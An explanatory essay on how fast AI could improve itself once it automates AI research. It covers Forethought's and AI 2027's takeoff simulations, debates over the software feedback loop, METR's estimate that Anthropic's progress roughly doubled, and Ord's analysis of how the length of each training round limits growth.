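| Progress at recent rates | Within one year | Within four months |
| --- | --- | --- |
| At least 3 years' worth | 57% | 41% |
| At least 10 years' worth | 18% | 12% |

The years in the left column count all AI progress, including progress from buying more chips. Forethought assumes that software accounts for half of it, so three years' worth of overall progress equals six years' worth of software progress.

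So most of the headline result comes from the initial jump. If software progress became eight times as fast and stayed there, a year would bring eight years of software progress, or four years of progress overall. The feedback loop would only have to keep research from slowing down too soon. At the median values it can't do much more than that, since r starts at 1.2 and drops below 1 after about a sixth of the distance to the limit. Ten years of overall progress in one year would be much harder, because software research would have to average 20 times its recent pace.

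Three years of progress is roughly the gap between GPT-2 and the first ChatGPT. Forethought expects a gain of that size, starting from AI that matches top experts in AI research, to produce systems that are significantly superhuman in many broad domains. For six years of progress, it uses an estimate by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt that a company might go from 30,000 AI researchers working at 30 times human speed to 30 million working at 120 times human speed. Each would lead the best human expert by about three times as much as that expert leads a median one, which would probably count as superintelligence by most definitions.

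These results depend on recent trends continuing. The simulation includes neither a radically better method of building AI nor the possibility that current methods stop working soon after AI takes over the research, so Forethought thinks the simulation underestimates the chance of extreme outcomes in both directions. Forethought recommends taking at most one significant figure of the results seriously.

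### The AI 2027 forecast and its predecessor

Kokotajlo and Lifland used a different method for the takeoff forecast behind *AI 2027*. They estimated how long human researchers would take to get from each milestone to the next without AI help or additional hardware, then divided this time by how much AI would speed up the research. Because the AI gets better along the way, they increased the speed-up gradually in a simulation.

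The forecast starts with the superhuman coder, followed by the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) and then the superintelligent AI researcher. This last system's lead over the best human researcher is twice that researcher's lead over the company's median researcher. Superintelligence requires a similar lead over human professionals at every cognitive task.

| Step | Humans alone | Speed-up from AI | Simulated time |
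| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Superhuman coder to SAR | 4 years, with a 15% chance of no gap | 5, rising to 25 | 0.3 years |
| SAR to superintelligent AI researcher | 19 years | 25, rising to 250 | 0.3 years |
| Superintelligent AI researcher to superintelligence | 95 years | 250, rising to 2,000 | 0.16 years |

Nineteen years of human research would take about nine months at a constant speed-up of 25 and four weeks at 250. The simulated median of nearly four months lies between the two. The median for the whole path from superhuman coder to superintelligence is about a year.

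The figure of 19 years shows how fragile these estimates are. Kokotajlo and Lifland assumed that it takes ten years' worth of human research to automate the company's median researcher and five more to reach SAR, which multiplies the total by 1.5. The next step is twice as large on their scale, so it multiplies the total by 1.5², from 15 years to about 34, an increase of 19. If getting from the median researcher to SAR took ten years instead of five, the same calculation would give 60 years instead of 19.

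Kokotajlo and Lifland knew that such guesses could be far off, and their 80% range for the step after SAR runs from about two weeks to 56 years. Three outside forecasters from the company FutureSearch gave a median of one year for that step, about three times the simulation's estimate. The five-year assumption also implies an r of about 4. Kokotajlo and Lifland defend a high value because they think jumps in the quality of AI thinking matter a great deal, but 4 is far above the 1.2 that Forethought settled on a few months later. Forethought put the chance of a takeoff faster than Kokotajlo and Lifland's median scenario at about 20%.

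Both forecasts draw partly on a model that Tom Davidson built in 2023 for Open Philanthropy. He measured progress by the effective computing power of the largest training run, which is the money spent times the hardware each dollar buys times the efficiency of the software. His best guess was that AI that can do all cognitive tasks would take 10,000 times as much effective computing power as AI that can do 20% of them.

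A simple calculation that assumed no help from AI gave eight years for this. Modelling human investment and its bottlenecks more carefully raised the estimate to about 12 years, and including AI's help with the research lowered it to about five. When Davidson allowed for uncertainty in the inputs, the median fell to about three years, with an 80% range from 0.8 to 12.5 years.

All of that time comes before strict AGI. Davidson gave only a best guess for the interval from AGI to superintelligence, which was less than a year. He reasoned that AGI would increase software research effort more than tenfold, while software efficiency was already doubling about once a year. With λ at 0.6, a tenfold increase in researchers would give only about four doublings in the first year. His guess therefore holds only if research effort grows by much more than tenfold, the feedback loop accelerates, or superintelligence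 isn't far beyond AGI.

### Can better ideas replace experiments?

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, an earlier analysis by Davidson and Daniel Eth, notes that sceptics often focus on hardware limits. The copies would all have to share the same chips for their experiments, which already use a lot of computing power. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went into experiments and only 10% into final training runs.

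Careful thinking can make up for some of the shortage of chips, but how much is disputed. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, which describes how easily one input can replace another. Forethought assumes an elasticity of 1 and gives thinking and computing power equal weight. A hundred times as much thinking then produces ten times as much research effort, with no ceiling. If the elasticity were 0.5, a hundred times as much thinking would only double research effort, and further thinking would not raise it above that.

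Nobody has a good measurement of this elasticity. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate it in 2025 from changes in the relative prices of labour and computing power. Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

Asking researchers doesn't settle which elasticity is right either. In an informal poll reported by Kokotajlo and Lifland, six AI safety researchers estimated how fast they would work with a tenth of their computing power. The median answer was 60% of normal speed, which Kokotajlo and Lifland lowered to 40% for researchers at leading companies. With λ at 0.6, an elasticity of 1 implies 50% and an elasticity of 0.5 implies 36%. Both fit the answers reasonably well, but they lead to very different futures once AI labour grows a hundredfold.

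Training may be a bottleneck too. Cunningham and colleagues cite work by Hans Gundlach and others, who found that training efficiency has improved about 2.5-fold a year at the largest scales but only 1.5-fold at small ones. Some apparent software progress may therefore be progress in using ever larger computers. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which better algorithms bring no benefit until a laboratory has enough computing power to exploit them. Software research on a fixed set of chips would then stall, no matter how many brilliant AI researchers worked on it.

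Progress could also come in short spurts if AI can improve only some parts of the process. If two necessary steps each use half a laboratory's computing power, eliminating the computing needed for one of them only doubles overall efficiency. Similarly, code that already runs at half the hardware's theoretical maximum speed can get at most twice as fast. Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, whom Forethought lists among the sceptics, doubt that a software explosion would continue past a single tenfold improvement in algorithms.

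In reality, the supply of chips would keep growing. That would help a lot in a two-year takeoff but hardly at all in a two-week one.

### Is the loop strong enough to sustain itself?

The standard model applies once AI does all the research. Cunningham and colleagues derive a more general condition that also covers the present, when people still do much of the research. They multiply r by how much a gain in software efficiency raises AI capability, and by how much that capability raises research effort. If the product is above 1, progress accelerates even without more people or chips. When AI does all the research and experiments aren't a bottleneck, doubling efficiency doubles research effort, so the condition is again r > 1.

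They measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many AI tests into one score. They set r at 1 because software efficiency and research inputs had both roughly tripled each year. They then used past models to estimate how quickly efficiency raises the score. On these numbers, the loop sustains itself if each extra point on the index makes research at least 15% more productive. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so it would have to make Anthropic's researchers at least 15% more productive than Opus 4.7 did.

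The actual effect seems to be smaller. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025 and had no clear effect on engineers' productivity. In 2026 Anthropic's engineers reported that AI made them about four times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues think this is very likely an overestimate, but even a fourfold gain over 16 points would be only 9% per point. The loop would have to be nearly twice as strong to sustain itself.

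Naam thinks it is much further away. In a guest post on Noahpinion, written before his essay on swarms, he estimated that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, let alone run away. He expects AI to improve itself autonomously one day, but with diminishing returns, and doubts that this will become a runaway process without a major conceptual breakthrough.

Much of the gap between these estimates may come from using different figures for how much AI helps researchers today. Cunningham and colleagues mention a survey in which technical workers reported becoming 1.4 to 2 times as productive, far less than Anthropic's engineers reported. Under their formula, those figures mean the loop would have to be about four to seven times as strong, which is close to Naam's range.

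However, these calculations use an average over 16 points, and AI's usefulness in research has probably been rising. If the whole fourfold gain had come in the last eight points, it would have averaged 19% per point, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues also expect the loop to be getting stronger, and say their result doesn't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

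The result also depends on r. One listed estimate is that software improves tenfold a year rather than threefold. If research inputs had still only tripled, r would be about 2.1 and the threshold would drop to 7%, so the 9% would exceed it. This still assumes that the engineers' fourfold figure is right.

The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas side with Naam. Smith's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* summarises their argument that each unit of AI progress has cost more than the last and that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. This is good evidence that β is above zero, but the models that predict an explosion already assume this. The outcome depends on whether β is larger than λ.

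Patel takes the other side in the same post, arguing that AI research is a lot like mathematics, where AI went from failing at simple sums to solving a famous problem within a few years. But mathematicians don't need a cluster of chips to test each idea, so the comparison is weakest where computing power is the bottleneck. There is also some evidence that progress has accelerated since the period these calculations cover. *Iron Makes Iron* reports an estimate by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, that Anthropic is now improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. Critics noted, however, that Anthropic's spending on computing power has grown even faster.

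Tom Cunningham and Parker Whitfill, two of the economists behind the 15% threshold, are cautious about relying on it. In a research note for METR (2026), they call their numerical estimates very loose and a first draft. They list many reasons why an acceleration might fizzle out, including shortages of data and computing power, but don't find overwhelming evidence for any of them. They can't rule out a long, rapid acceleration.

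Even if Naam is right about 2026, the loop could become much stronger once an AGI takes over the research that people still do. Its strength would then depend mainly on r and on how far thinking can replace experiments. Nobody has measured either in a laboratory where AI does all the research, because no such laboratory exists yet.

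## How much is AI speeding up AI research now?

No company has handed all its research to AI, but Anthropic relies on AI heavily enough that outsiders could look for an effect on its progress. METR did so using the company's internal data. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026, METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had before October 2025. METR thought AI was probably responsible for most of the speedup.

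### How METR measured the pace

METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), their effort equalled that of about two and a half full-time people, and they held about fifteen interviews. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models. The data included test scores for unreleased models, records of algorithmic efficiency, the computing power used for training, and spending on AI agents, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

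The main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a set of online notes, explains the method. A statistical model estimates both how capable each AI system is and how hard each test is from the systems' test results, so a system can get a score without taking every test. AECI covers about 300 AI models and hundreds of tests, most of them internal. Its scores aren't directly comparable with Epoch's public ones because little data links the two sets of tests.

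Analysts check for acceleration by fitting one straight line to the earlier scores and another to the later ones, then comparing the slopes. METR found that Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

The result depends on how METR analyses the data. Bot Mutiny reports that other reasonable choices gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR offers two explanations for the lower all-developer figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, in which case some of its apparent acceleration isn't real. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, which would make its own scores the better guide.

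Much of the evidence for a change of pace comes from models that the public can't use. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three, which METR calls Models 2, 3 and 4, that finished training between July and October 2026. Anthropic reported a speed-up of 1.7 when it released its Haiku 5.5 model, and METR then got a higher figure by adding newer, unreleased models. Mowshowitz concedes that someone looking only at public models could argue that progress jumped once, when Anthropic developed its Mythos model, and then continued at the old pace.

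METR's overall judgement also draws on interviews and other internal data. Most of the staff who worked on the study estimated a speed-up of about 2 times, but they would not be surprised by 1.3 or 3. They had not expected this much acceleration. Their reasoning, reprinted from the study in German in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, was that research has diminishing returns and depends on growing computing power, so a large acceleration would probably require a remarkable increase in something else. Mowshowitz says Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

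Outsiders can check little of this. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from the study, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the decision in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but said revealing what drives the speed-up would help other developers go faster too.

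Mowshowitz thinks METR is implying that the hidden evidence makes a stronger case than the published evidence. He may be right, but METR also says that much of the hidden evidence can plausibly be interpreted in several ways, and that researchers at both organisations are unsure how to fit it together. I therefore treat the factor of 2 as the considered opinion of well-informed people, and the 1.9 as a measurement of something narrower.

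### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. On the simplest reading, if Anthropic's rate of progress went from 1 to 2, AI contributed 0.8 of the increase and other causes 0.2. Without AI's contribution the rate would be 1.2, so AI makes progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. METR calls the 80% substantially uncertain, so the 1.7 is uncertain too.

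The obvious alternative explanation for the acceleration is more computing power. Training compute, the computing power used to train models, was already growing before October 2025, so it could explain the acceleration only if it had started growing faster. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. This partly answers the critics who pointed to Anthropic's rising spending on computing power. But METR's statement covers only training, and a company can also buy chips for experiments or for running the AI that its researchers use.

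New methods are harder to rule out as a cause. Epoch AI compared four measures of AI progress and found strong evidence of acceleration in three, apparently because of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. These models brought a one-off jump in performance and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. A good new training method can therefore speed up progress even if AI does none of the research. METR thinks that causes other than AI probably played a large part in Anthropic's acceleration in late 2025, and that AI's share has grown since.

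Anthropic's own estimates were slightly lower. In its public risk report of August 2026, the company said that AI had greatly sped up its research but had not yet doubled the pace. Benzinga (2026) noted that the company had become less confident in this assessment because models had begun to do so well on its most concrete tests that further improvement no longer showed.

METR also read a private version of the risk report. Its central estimate was just below 2, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Anthropic thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered a factor above 2 plausible. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private version.

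A 1.7-fold speed-up from AI would fit Anthropic's public claim, since other causes could account for the rest of the doubling. But METR concluded that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR staff agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thought it plausible that these models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

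### Why employees' estimates are so much higher

In informal Slack polls, Anthropic employees who used the most capable internal model said on average that it made them around 12 times as productive. This was double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considered the polls very weak evidence because people answered with little effort and faster individuals don't make the whole company faster by the same factor.

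People can also be wrong about whether AI helps them at all. Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding* quotes the results of a 2025 METR trial in which 16 experienced developers worked on 246 programming tasks, with AI randomly allowed or forbidden for each task. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24% and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%, but they took 19% longer with AI.

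That trial tested tools from early 2025, so its result is weak evidence of how useful AI is in late 2026. By February 2026, METR had data suggesting that newer tools do speed developers up, but its trial method had become unreliable. The lesson about self-reports still applies. In May 2026, METR reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and found that a staff survey provided little evidence, partly because the sample was small and because of how Anthropic had framed the questions.

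A broader survey produced much lower numbers than the Slack polls. Respondents told METR (2026) that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026, and they expected 2.5 by March 2027. METR's employees gave the lowest answers of any group, possibly because they knew about the earlier trial. An early look at respondents' public work suggested that the highest estimates were exaggerated.

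Counting code avoids relying on people's impressions. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* that its engineers were each producing eight times as much code in the second quarter of 2026 as in earlier years. But the company said this figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures quantity rather than quality.

Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, examined what an eightfold increase in code implies. Suppose engineers used to spend half their time coding, and each piece of code still requires as much planning and discussion as before. By Amdahl's law, even instantaneous coding would then only double the amount of code they produce. An eightfold increase must mean that AI has sped up the other work too, or that engineers now write a lot of code they once wouldn't have thought worth writing. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with his analysis.

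It is also unclear how to convert individual productivity into overall progress. When Anthropic's staff reported being about four times as productive, the company estimated that the gain would have to be roughly ten times larger to double overall progress. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* is very sceptical of this and expects a fortyfold speed-up of researchers' work to do much more than double progress. METR's later findings partly support this scepticism, since the pace of progress has roughly doubled while even the staff's own estimate of their productivity gain is only twelvefold. But if AI caused less of the acceleration than METR believes, Anthropic's conversion could still be right.

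### Can AI do the hard parts of research?

The index mostly measures what METR calls well-specified tasks, which a computer program or a language model can grade. Chan and Huamani, in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, contrast these with "messy" tasks that are harder to define. Deciding which research direction deserves a year of work is a messy task, and nobody can grade the answer right away. METR warns that the acceleration may not extend to such work. It also warns that the index could understate AI's real-world effects, which have sometimes grown faster than the index.

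Anthropic's internal tests show very rapid gains on well-specified work. In one test, each new model tries to make training code run faster. Tom's Hardware reports that Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast in May 2025, while Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. Claude's success rate on the company's hardest and least clearly specified coding tasks also rose by 50 percentage points in six months, to 76%. So the gains extend beyond well-specified work, although even a vaguely described coding task usually ends in a program that someone can run. All these figures come from Anthropic, and nobody has audited them.

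In September 2026, however, Naam argued that OpenAI's results were flat on tasks taken from actual research. If so, benchmark scores can rise quickly while AI improves little at the work that matters most for building the next generation of AI.

The test by Kirgis and colleagues in July 2026 supports the same conclusion. Their agents could handle the engineering for two papers but not the central questions. Two papers are a small sample, and Anthropic has since finished training stronger models. The result is also compatible with METR's. An AI that can do the engineering but not choose the questions would fail when left alone, yet it could greatly speed up a laboratory whose researchers choose the questions.

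Anthropic staff told METR that AI speeds up the company's research mainly by assisting people, although METR saw some signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon play a larger role. According to McCandlish's summary, METR concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic said that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research work, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings. Benjamin Todd, quoted by Mowshowitz, extrapolates that Claude will lead the company's research by mid-2027 and plausibly do nearly all of it by the end of that year. Extrapolating from a few months of data is risky, particularly if the remaining work is the hardest for AI to do.

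### What a doubled rate implies

If METR is right, AI is already noticeably speeding up the development of better AI. This is recursive self-improvement in the broad sense, with humans still directing the research. That doesn't mean the process can sustain itself, because a better assistant can double the rate of progress once, and the rate may then level off or fall as good ideas become harder to find.

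Takeoff depends on how much the next stretch of progress raises the rate again. Suppose the rate is now 2, so two years' worth of progress at the old pace takes one year. The table shows three ways this could continue, assuming for simplicity that the rate changes only after each further two years' worth of progress.

| Effect of each two years' worth of progress | Next two years' worth takes | Next eight years' worth takes |
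| --- | --- | --- |
| The rate stays at 2 | 1 year | 4 years |
| The rate rises by 1 (to 3, 4, 5) | 1 year | 2.6 years |
| The rate doubles (to 4, 8, 16) | 1 year | 1.9 years |

All three continuations fit a single observed doubling and look the same for the first year. METR saw no evidence of major bottlenecks in algorithms, data or computing power for training and experiments that would prevent further progress in the next 12 months. But its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the study, and it isn't confident in its current view.

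None of these cases starts with years of progress in days. Making two years of progress in a week requires a rate of about 104 years of progress per year, 52 times the current rate. Even if the rate keeps doubling as in the last row, the first two-year step to take less than a week begins almost two years from now, after 12 years of progress. Software might be close to its limits by then, since Forethought put those limits at 6 to 16 years of progress at recent rates.

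The table also assumes that research keeps working in roughly the same way. METR measured a company in which people still make the most important contributions. Replacing them could raise the rate suddenly, as in the earlier example where automating the last tenth of the work made research eleven times faster. A measured factor of 2 therefore doesn't rule out a much faster takeoff after AGI, though it isn't direct evidence for one.

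## What limits how short each round of improvement can be?

AI improves in rounds. Researchers, human or AI, have to design a better system, build it and test it before it can start work on its successor. The standard growth model instead treats AI research as a smooth process, in which every gain immediately speeds up the search for the next one. Ord calls the length of one round the *generation time*, and in his August 2026 paper he argues that it largely determines whether growth could run away to infinity.

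Smooth growth equations can leave out the time each round of improvement takes. Bostrom's book includes an illustrative growth curve for self-improving AI that reaches infinity after 18 months. *Davis on AI capability and motivation*, an article from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, quotes his caveat that the assumptions would fail near the physical limits of computing, if not sooner. The curve would also fail if each new system needed a three-month training run, because only six systems could follow one another in 18 months, and six finite improvements can't add up to infinity.

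### Ord's theorem

Let Aₙ be an AI system's capability after n rounds, ΔAₙ the gain from a round, and Tₙ the time that round n takes. Ord proves that capability has a mathematical singularity if and only if

ΣTₙ is finite and ΣΔAₙ = +∞

Capability passes every level by some finite date if and only if infinitely many rounds fit into a finite time and their gains add up without limit. If the durations have no finite sum, only finitely many rounds finish before any given date, and each adds a finite amount, so capability is still finite on that date. If the gains have a finite sum, capability never rises above a fixed level. When both conditions hold, infinitely many rounds finish by some date, and capability has passed every level by then.

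Larger gains per round can't produce a singularity if the rounds shorten too slowly. In one of Ord's examples, round n takes 1/n units of time and multiplies A by 2 to the power A. Starting from 1, A has 620 digits after four rounds, but there is no singularity because the total time, 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, grows without limit. In another example, round n takes 1/n^1.01 units of time and adds only 1/n to A, and there is a singularity despite the much smaller gains.

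The distinction matters less for takeoff than it may seem, because takeoff needs only a finite improvement, and a model without a singularity can still describe a very fast takeoff. If the first round takes a day, a million rounds take 14.4 days on the first schedule and 13.5 on the second. The schedules differ dramatically only much later, as the second approaches its singularity at about 101 days.

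Generation time is also different from doubling time. If a month-long round makes a system a thousand times as capable, the average doubling time is three days, but the better system isn't available until the month is over. If every round takes a month and the gains keep growing, the doubling time falls towards zero, but there is never a singularity.

Early measurements can't show which kind of growth is under way. Ord gives the example of a capability that grows by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after. If that pattern continued, the capability would eventually outgrow any exponential but would still be finite on every date.

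Even a real singularity in some measure could be harmless. For example, a system's average time between failures becomes infinite when it stops making mistakes, which means only that its reliability has reached 100%. Ord makes the same point about METR's time horizon, the length of task that an AI can complete at a given success rate. An infinite horizon would show perfect reliability on tasks like those in the test, but the system might still learn slowly or lack creativity.

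### Growth when rounds have a minimum length

If no round can be shorter than some fixed time, the durations can't have a finite sum, so there is no singularity. Ord thinks it very unlikely that anyone could make rounds arbitrarily short. Growth could still be faster than exponential for as long as the gain per round kept rising. If each round instead improves capability by the same percentage, he expects an explosion to go through four phases:

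- Human researchers set the pace, and capability grows exponentially.
- AI takes over more of the research and the rounds get shorter, so growth is faster than exponential.
- The rounds reach their minimum length. Growth is exponential again, at a much higher rate.
- Capability approaches a ceiling and levels off.

Silicon chips, neural networks or gaps in the training data might set a ceiling well below the limits of intelligence itself. Progress could still be fast without a singularity. Ord notes that if AI made research ten times as fast and the rate then stayed constant, each year would bring a decade of progress.

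### Solomonoff's example

The idea of ever shorter rounds goes back at least to *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (Solomonoff, 1985), which describes artificial computer scientists who improve the hardware they run on. In Ord's simplified version, computers become twice as fast in two years. The artificial scientists then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after it six months, and so on. The total time is 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years, at which point computing speed becomes infinite.

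Solomonoff's own model also included spending. He assumed that the cost of computing halves every four years with human researchers alone. If the annual budget could initially buy as much AI research capacity as the whole computer science community has, his equations reach infinity in about four and a half years. With a tenth of that budget they take 11 years, and with a hundredth about 21 and a half. He conceded that "infinity is a bit high" but thought those 11 years would bring at least a hundredfold increase.

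Suppose no doubling can take less than a month. Each round in the simplified example is one doubling, so this is also a minimum generation time. The first five rounds still take 24, 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months. The sixth takes a month instead of about three weeks, and every later round also takes a month.

| Doublings | Computers faster by | Months, no minimum | Months, one-month minimum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
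| 1 | 2 times | 24 | 24 |
| 5 | 32 times | 46.5 | 46.5 |
| 10 | 1,024 times | 47.95 | 51.5 |
| 20 | about a million times | just under 48 | 61.5 |
| Infinitely many | infinite | 48 | never |

The minimum round length prevents the singularity but delays the thousandfold improvement by only three and a half months, because most of the time goes into the early rounds, which the minimum doesn't affect. The end is less sudden, since doublings six to ten take five months instead of about six weeks.

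A one-year minimum would matter far more. Ten doublings would then take 11 years, and for hardware this is more realistic, because even the fastest thinkers have to wait for factories. *Sustained Strong Recursion* argues that giving Intel's engineers faster computers would hardly speed up progress in chips, perhaps cutting the doubling time from 18 months to 17, because computing power isn't what holds them back. Solomonoff's researchers are programs and would gain much more, but they couldn't speed up construction and manufacturing just by thinking faster.

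### A lower bound on the total time

Whatever form growth takes, a simple bound applies:

total time ≥ number of rounds × length of the shortest round

The number of rounds needed depends on how much each one improves capability. A thousandfold improvement takes ten rounds if each doubles capability, but only three if each multiplies it by ten. Nobody knows how much improvement superintelligence requires, so the thousandfold target in this table is only an example.

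| Gain per round | Rounds needed | If the shortest takes 3 months | If the shortest takes 1 week | If the shortest takes 1 hour |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 times | 10 | at least 30 months | at least 10 weeks | at least 10 hours |
| 10 times | 3 | at least 9 months | at least 3 weeks | at least 3 hours |
| 1,000 times | 1 | at least 3 months | at least 1 week | at least 1 hour |

A transition within days therefore needs either very short rounds or very few rounds with large gains. Ten doublings in three days would require rounds averaging about seven hours.

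Laboratories can overlap their projects, so new models may come out more often than once per generation time. The bound still holds for any chain of systems in which each helps build the next, because a system can't contribute before it exists.

### How long each kind of round takes

AI could improve itself in several ways, and the length of each round depends on which one it uses. Ord estimates that designing a successor to extreme ultraviolet lithography, the method used to print the most advanced chips, takes decades. Designing better pretraining (the long first stage of training, which uses huge amounts of data) takes months. Improving a scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and instructions, can take seconds.

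| What AI improves | Length of one round | What the improvement can change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chip-making methods | Years to decades | The cost and speed of all later hardware |
| Chip design | Probably a year or more | How much AI work a chip can do |
| Pretraining | About 3 months for the training run alone | Most of a model's knowledge and basic ability |
| Post-training | Probably weeks | Reasoning, specific skills and behaviour |
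| Software around a fixed model | Seconds to hours | How well the system uses the model's existing abilities |

The figures for chip design and post-training are rough guesses. Manufacturing a finished chip design takes months, so rounds of chip improvement can't be very short. Post-training covers fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from a score. How long post-training takes depends on the amount of practice. Ord suggests requiring laboratories to report their generation times, especially for pretraining and for reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check.

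The three-month figure comes from Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), which also put the gap between frontier models at one to two years. That gap has probably shrunk. Anthropic finished training three of the models in METR's study between July and October 2026, although outsiders can't tell whether it pretrained each from scratch.

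It is harder to say how much of a system's capability each route can affect. In estimating r, Forethought raised the figure from 2.8 to 4 to include improvements made after the main training run. This implies that such improvements accounted for about 30% of past software progress, and the slower pretraining route for the other 70%. The 30% is only a guide, because an AGI might get much more out of post-training than people have.

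The fastest ways to improve a system seem to have the least room for growth. Ord expects that a fixed model repeatedly rewriting its own scaffold would make some gains and then stall, because the scaffold is a tiny part of what makes a system good at AI research. Suppose the first rewrite adds 50% of the system's original performance, the next 25%, the next 12.5%, and so on. Even at a thousand rewrites an hour, its performance would never quite double. In the theorem's terms, the rounds could be almost arbitrarily short, but the gains have a finite sum.

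Hardware, by contrast, may have a great deal of room for growth, but an AI can't use it within days if each round of improvement takes years. In *Three types of intelligence explosion*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) estimate that each of the feedback loops they consider, including those through chip technology and the whole industrial supply chain, could raise effective computing power by 20 to 30 powers of ten before reaching physical limits.

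### Can training runs get shorter?

Pretraining is the difficult case because it can change much of what a model can do but takes months. More efficient training methods can shorten it. If a new method needs half as much computation, a laboratory can train an equally capable model in half the time instead of a better one in the same time.

Forethought used this idea to estimate how much retraining would slow an intelligence explosion. It assumed that without retraining, software efficiency has to double about five times before the pace of progress doubles. This matches the earlier example with λ at 0.6 and β at 0.4. To double the pace with retraining, the laboratory must also halve the training time, which requires a sixth doubling of efficiency. Progress still accelerates, but each doubling of the pace takes about 20% more software progress.

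That estimate assumes that training runs get shorter gradually, as AI takes over more of the research. Forethought also simulated a sudden start, in which AI takes over completely while training still takes 100 days and software efficiency is already doubling roughly every month. The table shows how many months the model takes to reach infinity.

| Software doublings needed to double the pace | No retraining | First run takes 30 days | First run takes 100 days |
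| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4.3 | 8 | 16 | 27 |
| 3 | 5 | 10 | 16 |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 3.2 | 4.6 |

In a rough research note, Forethought concludes that an intelligence explosion in less than ten months is unlikely unless training runs are already shorter when it begins, or improvements that need no retraining turn out to be large. Its simulation can still reach infinity because it updates the model continuously instead of in separate rounds. It couldn't if each training run had a minimum length, although it might still reach superintelligence.

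All of this depends on being able to spread training over more chips. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) points out that training runs and experiments include calculations that have to wait for earlier ones. More chips let a laboratory run more experiments at once, but shortening each one requires better technology, such as faster chips. A laboratory also couldn't avoid the wait by trying every possible model at once, because even if each of a model's 10 trillion weights could only be 0 or 1, there would be 2 to the power of 10 trillion possible models.

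Trammell, an economist at Epoch AI, applies the same reasoning to research as a whole. No number of today's engineers with today's tools could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would need several rounds of designing, installing and testing. He argues that there is always a limit to how much research effort people or AIs can usefully apply at once. Better tools, such as an accurate simulator of the factory, can raise that limit.

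Standard growth models leave the limit out, which weakens the case for an explosion based on past values of r. Human research may never have come close to the limit, while millions of AI researchers could reach it quickly. If the limit rises as fast as their research effort, the standard results hold. If it rises more slowly, the explosion takes longer, and if it rises too slowly, automation speeds up growth but doesn't keep it accelerating. Trammell still thinks automating research would probably lead to a technological explosion, but he says researchers have barely studied how fast the limit rises.

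### Data that has to come from the world

Reed (2026) argues in *The Goodhart Singularity* that automating AI research isn't enough for superintelligence, because models also need deployment and data collection in the real world. If so, the slowest necessary source of data could set the minimum length of a round. A laboratory that needs to learn from the result of a year-long project, for example, can't get that result sooner by buying more chips.

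Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) argues that even if current methods need millions of examples of every job, an AI that was superhuman at AI research could look for a method that learns from as few examples as a person does. Such methods must be possible, since people already learn this way. According to *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, an article in the AI publication Transformer, a teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours, while the self-driving company Waymo needed vastly more practice.

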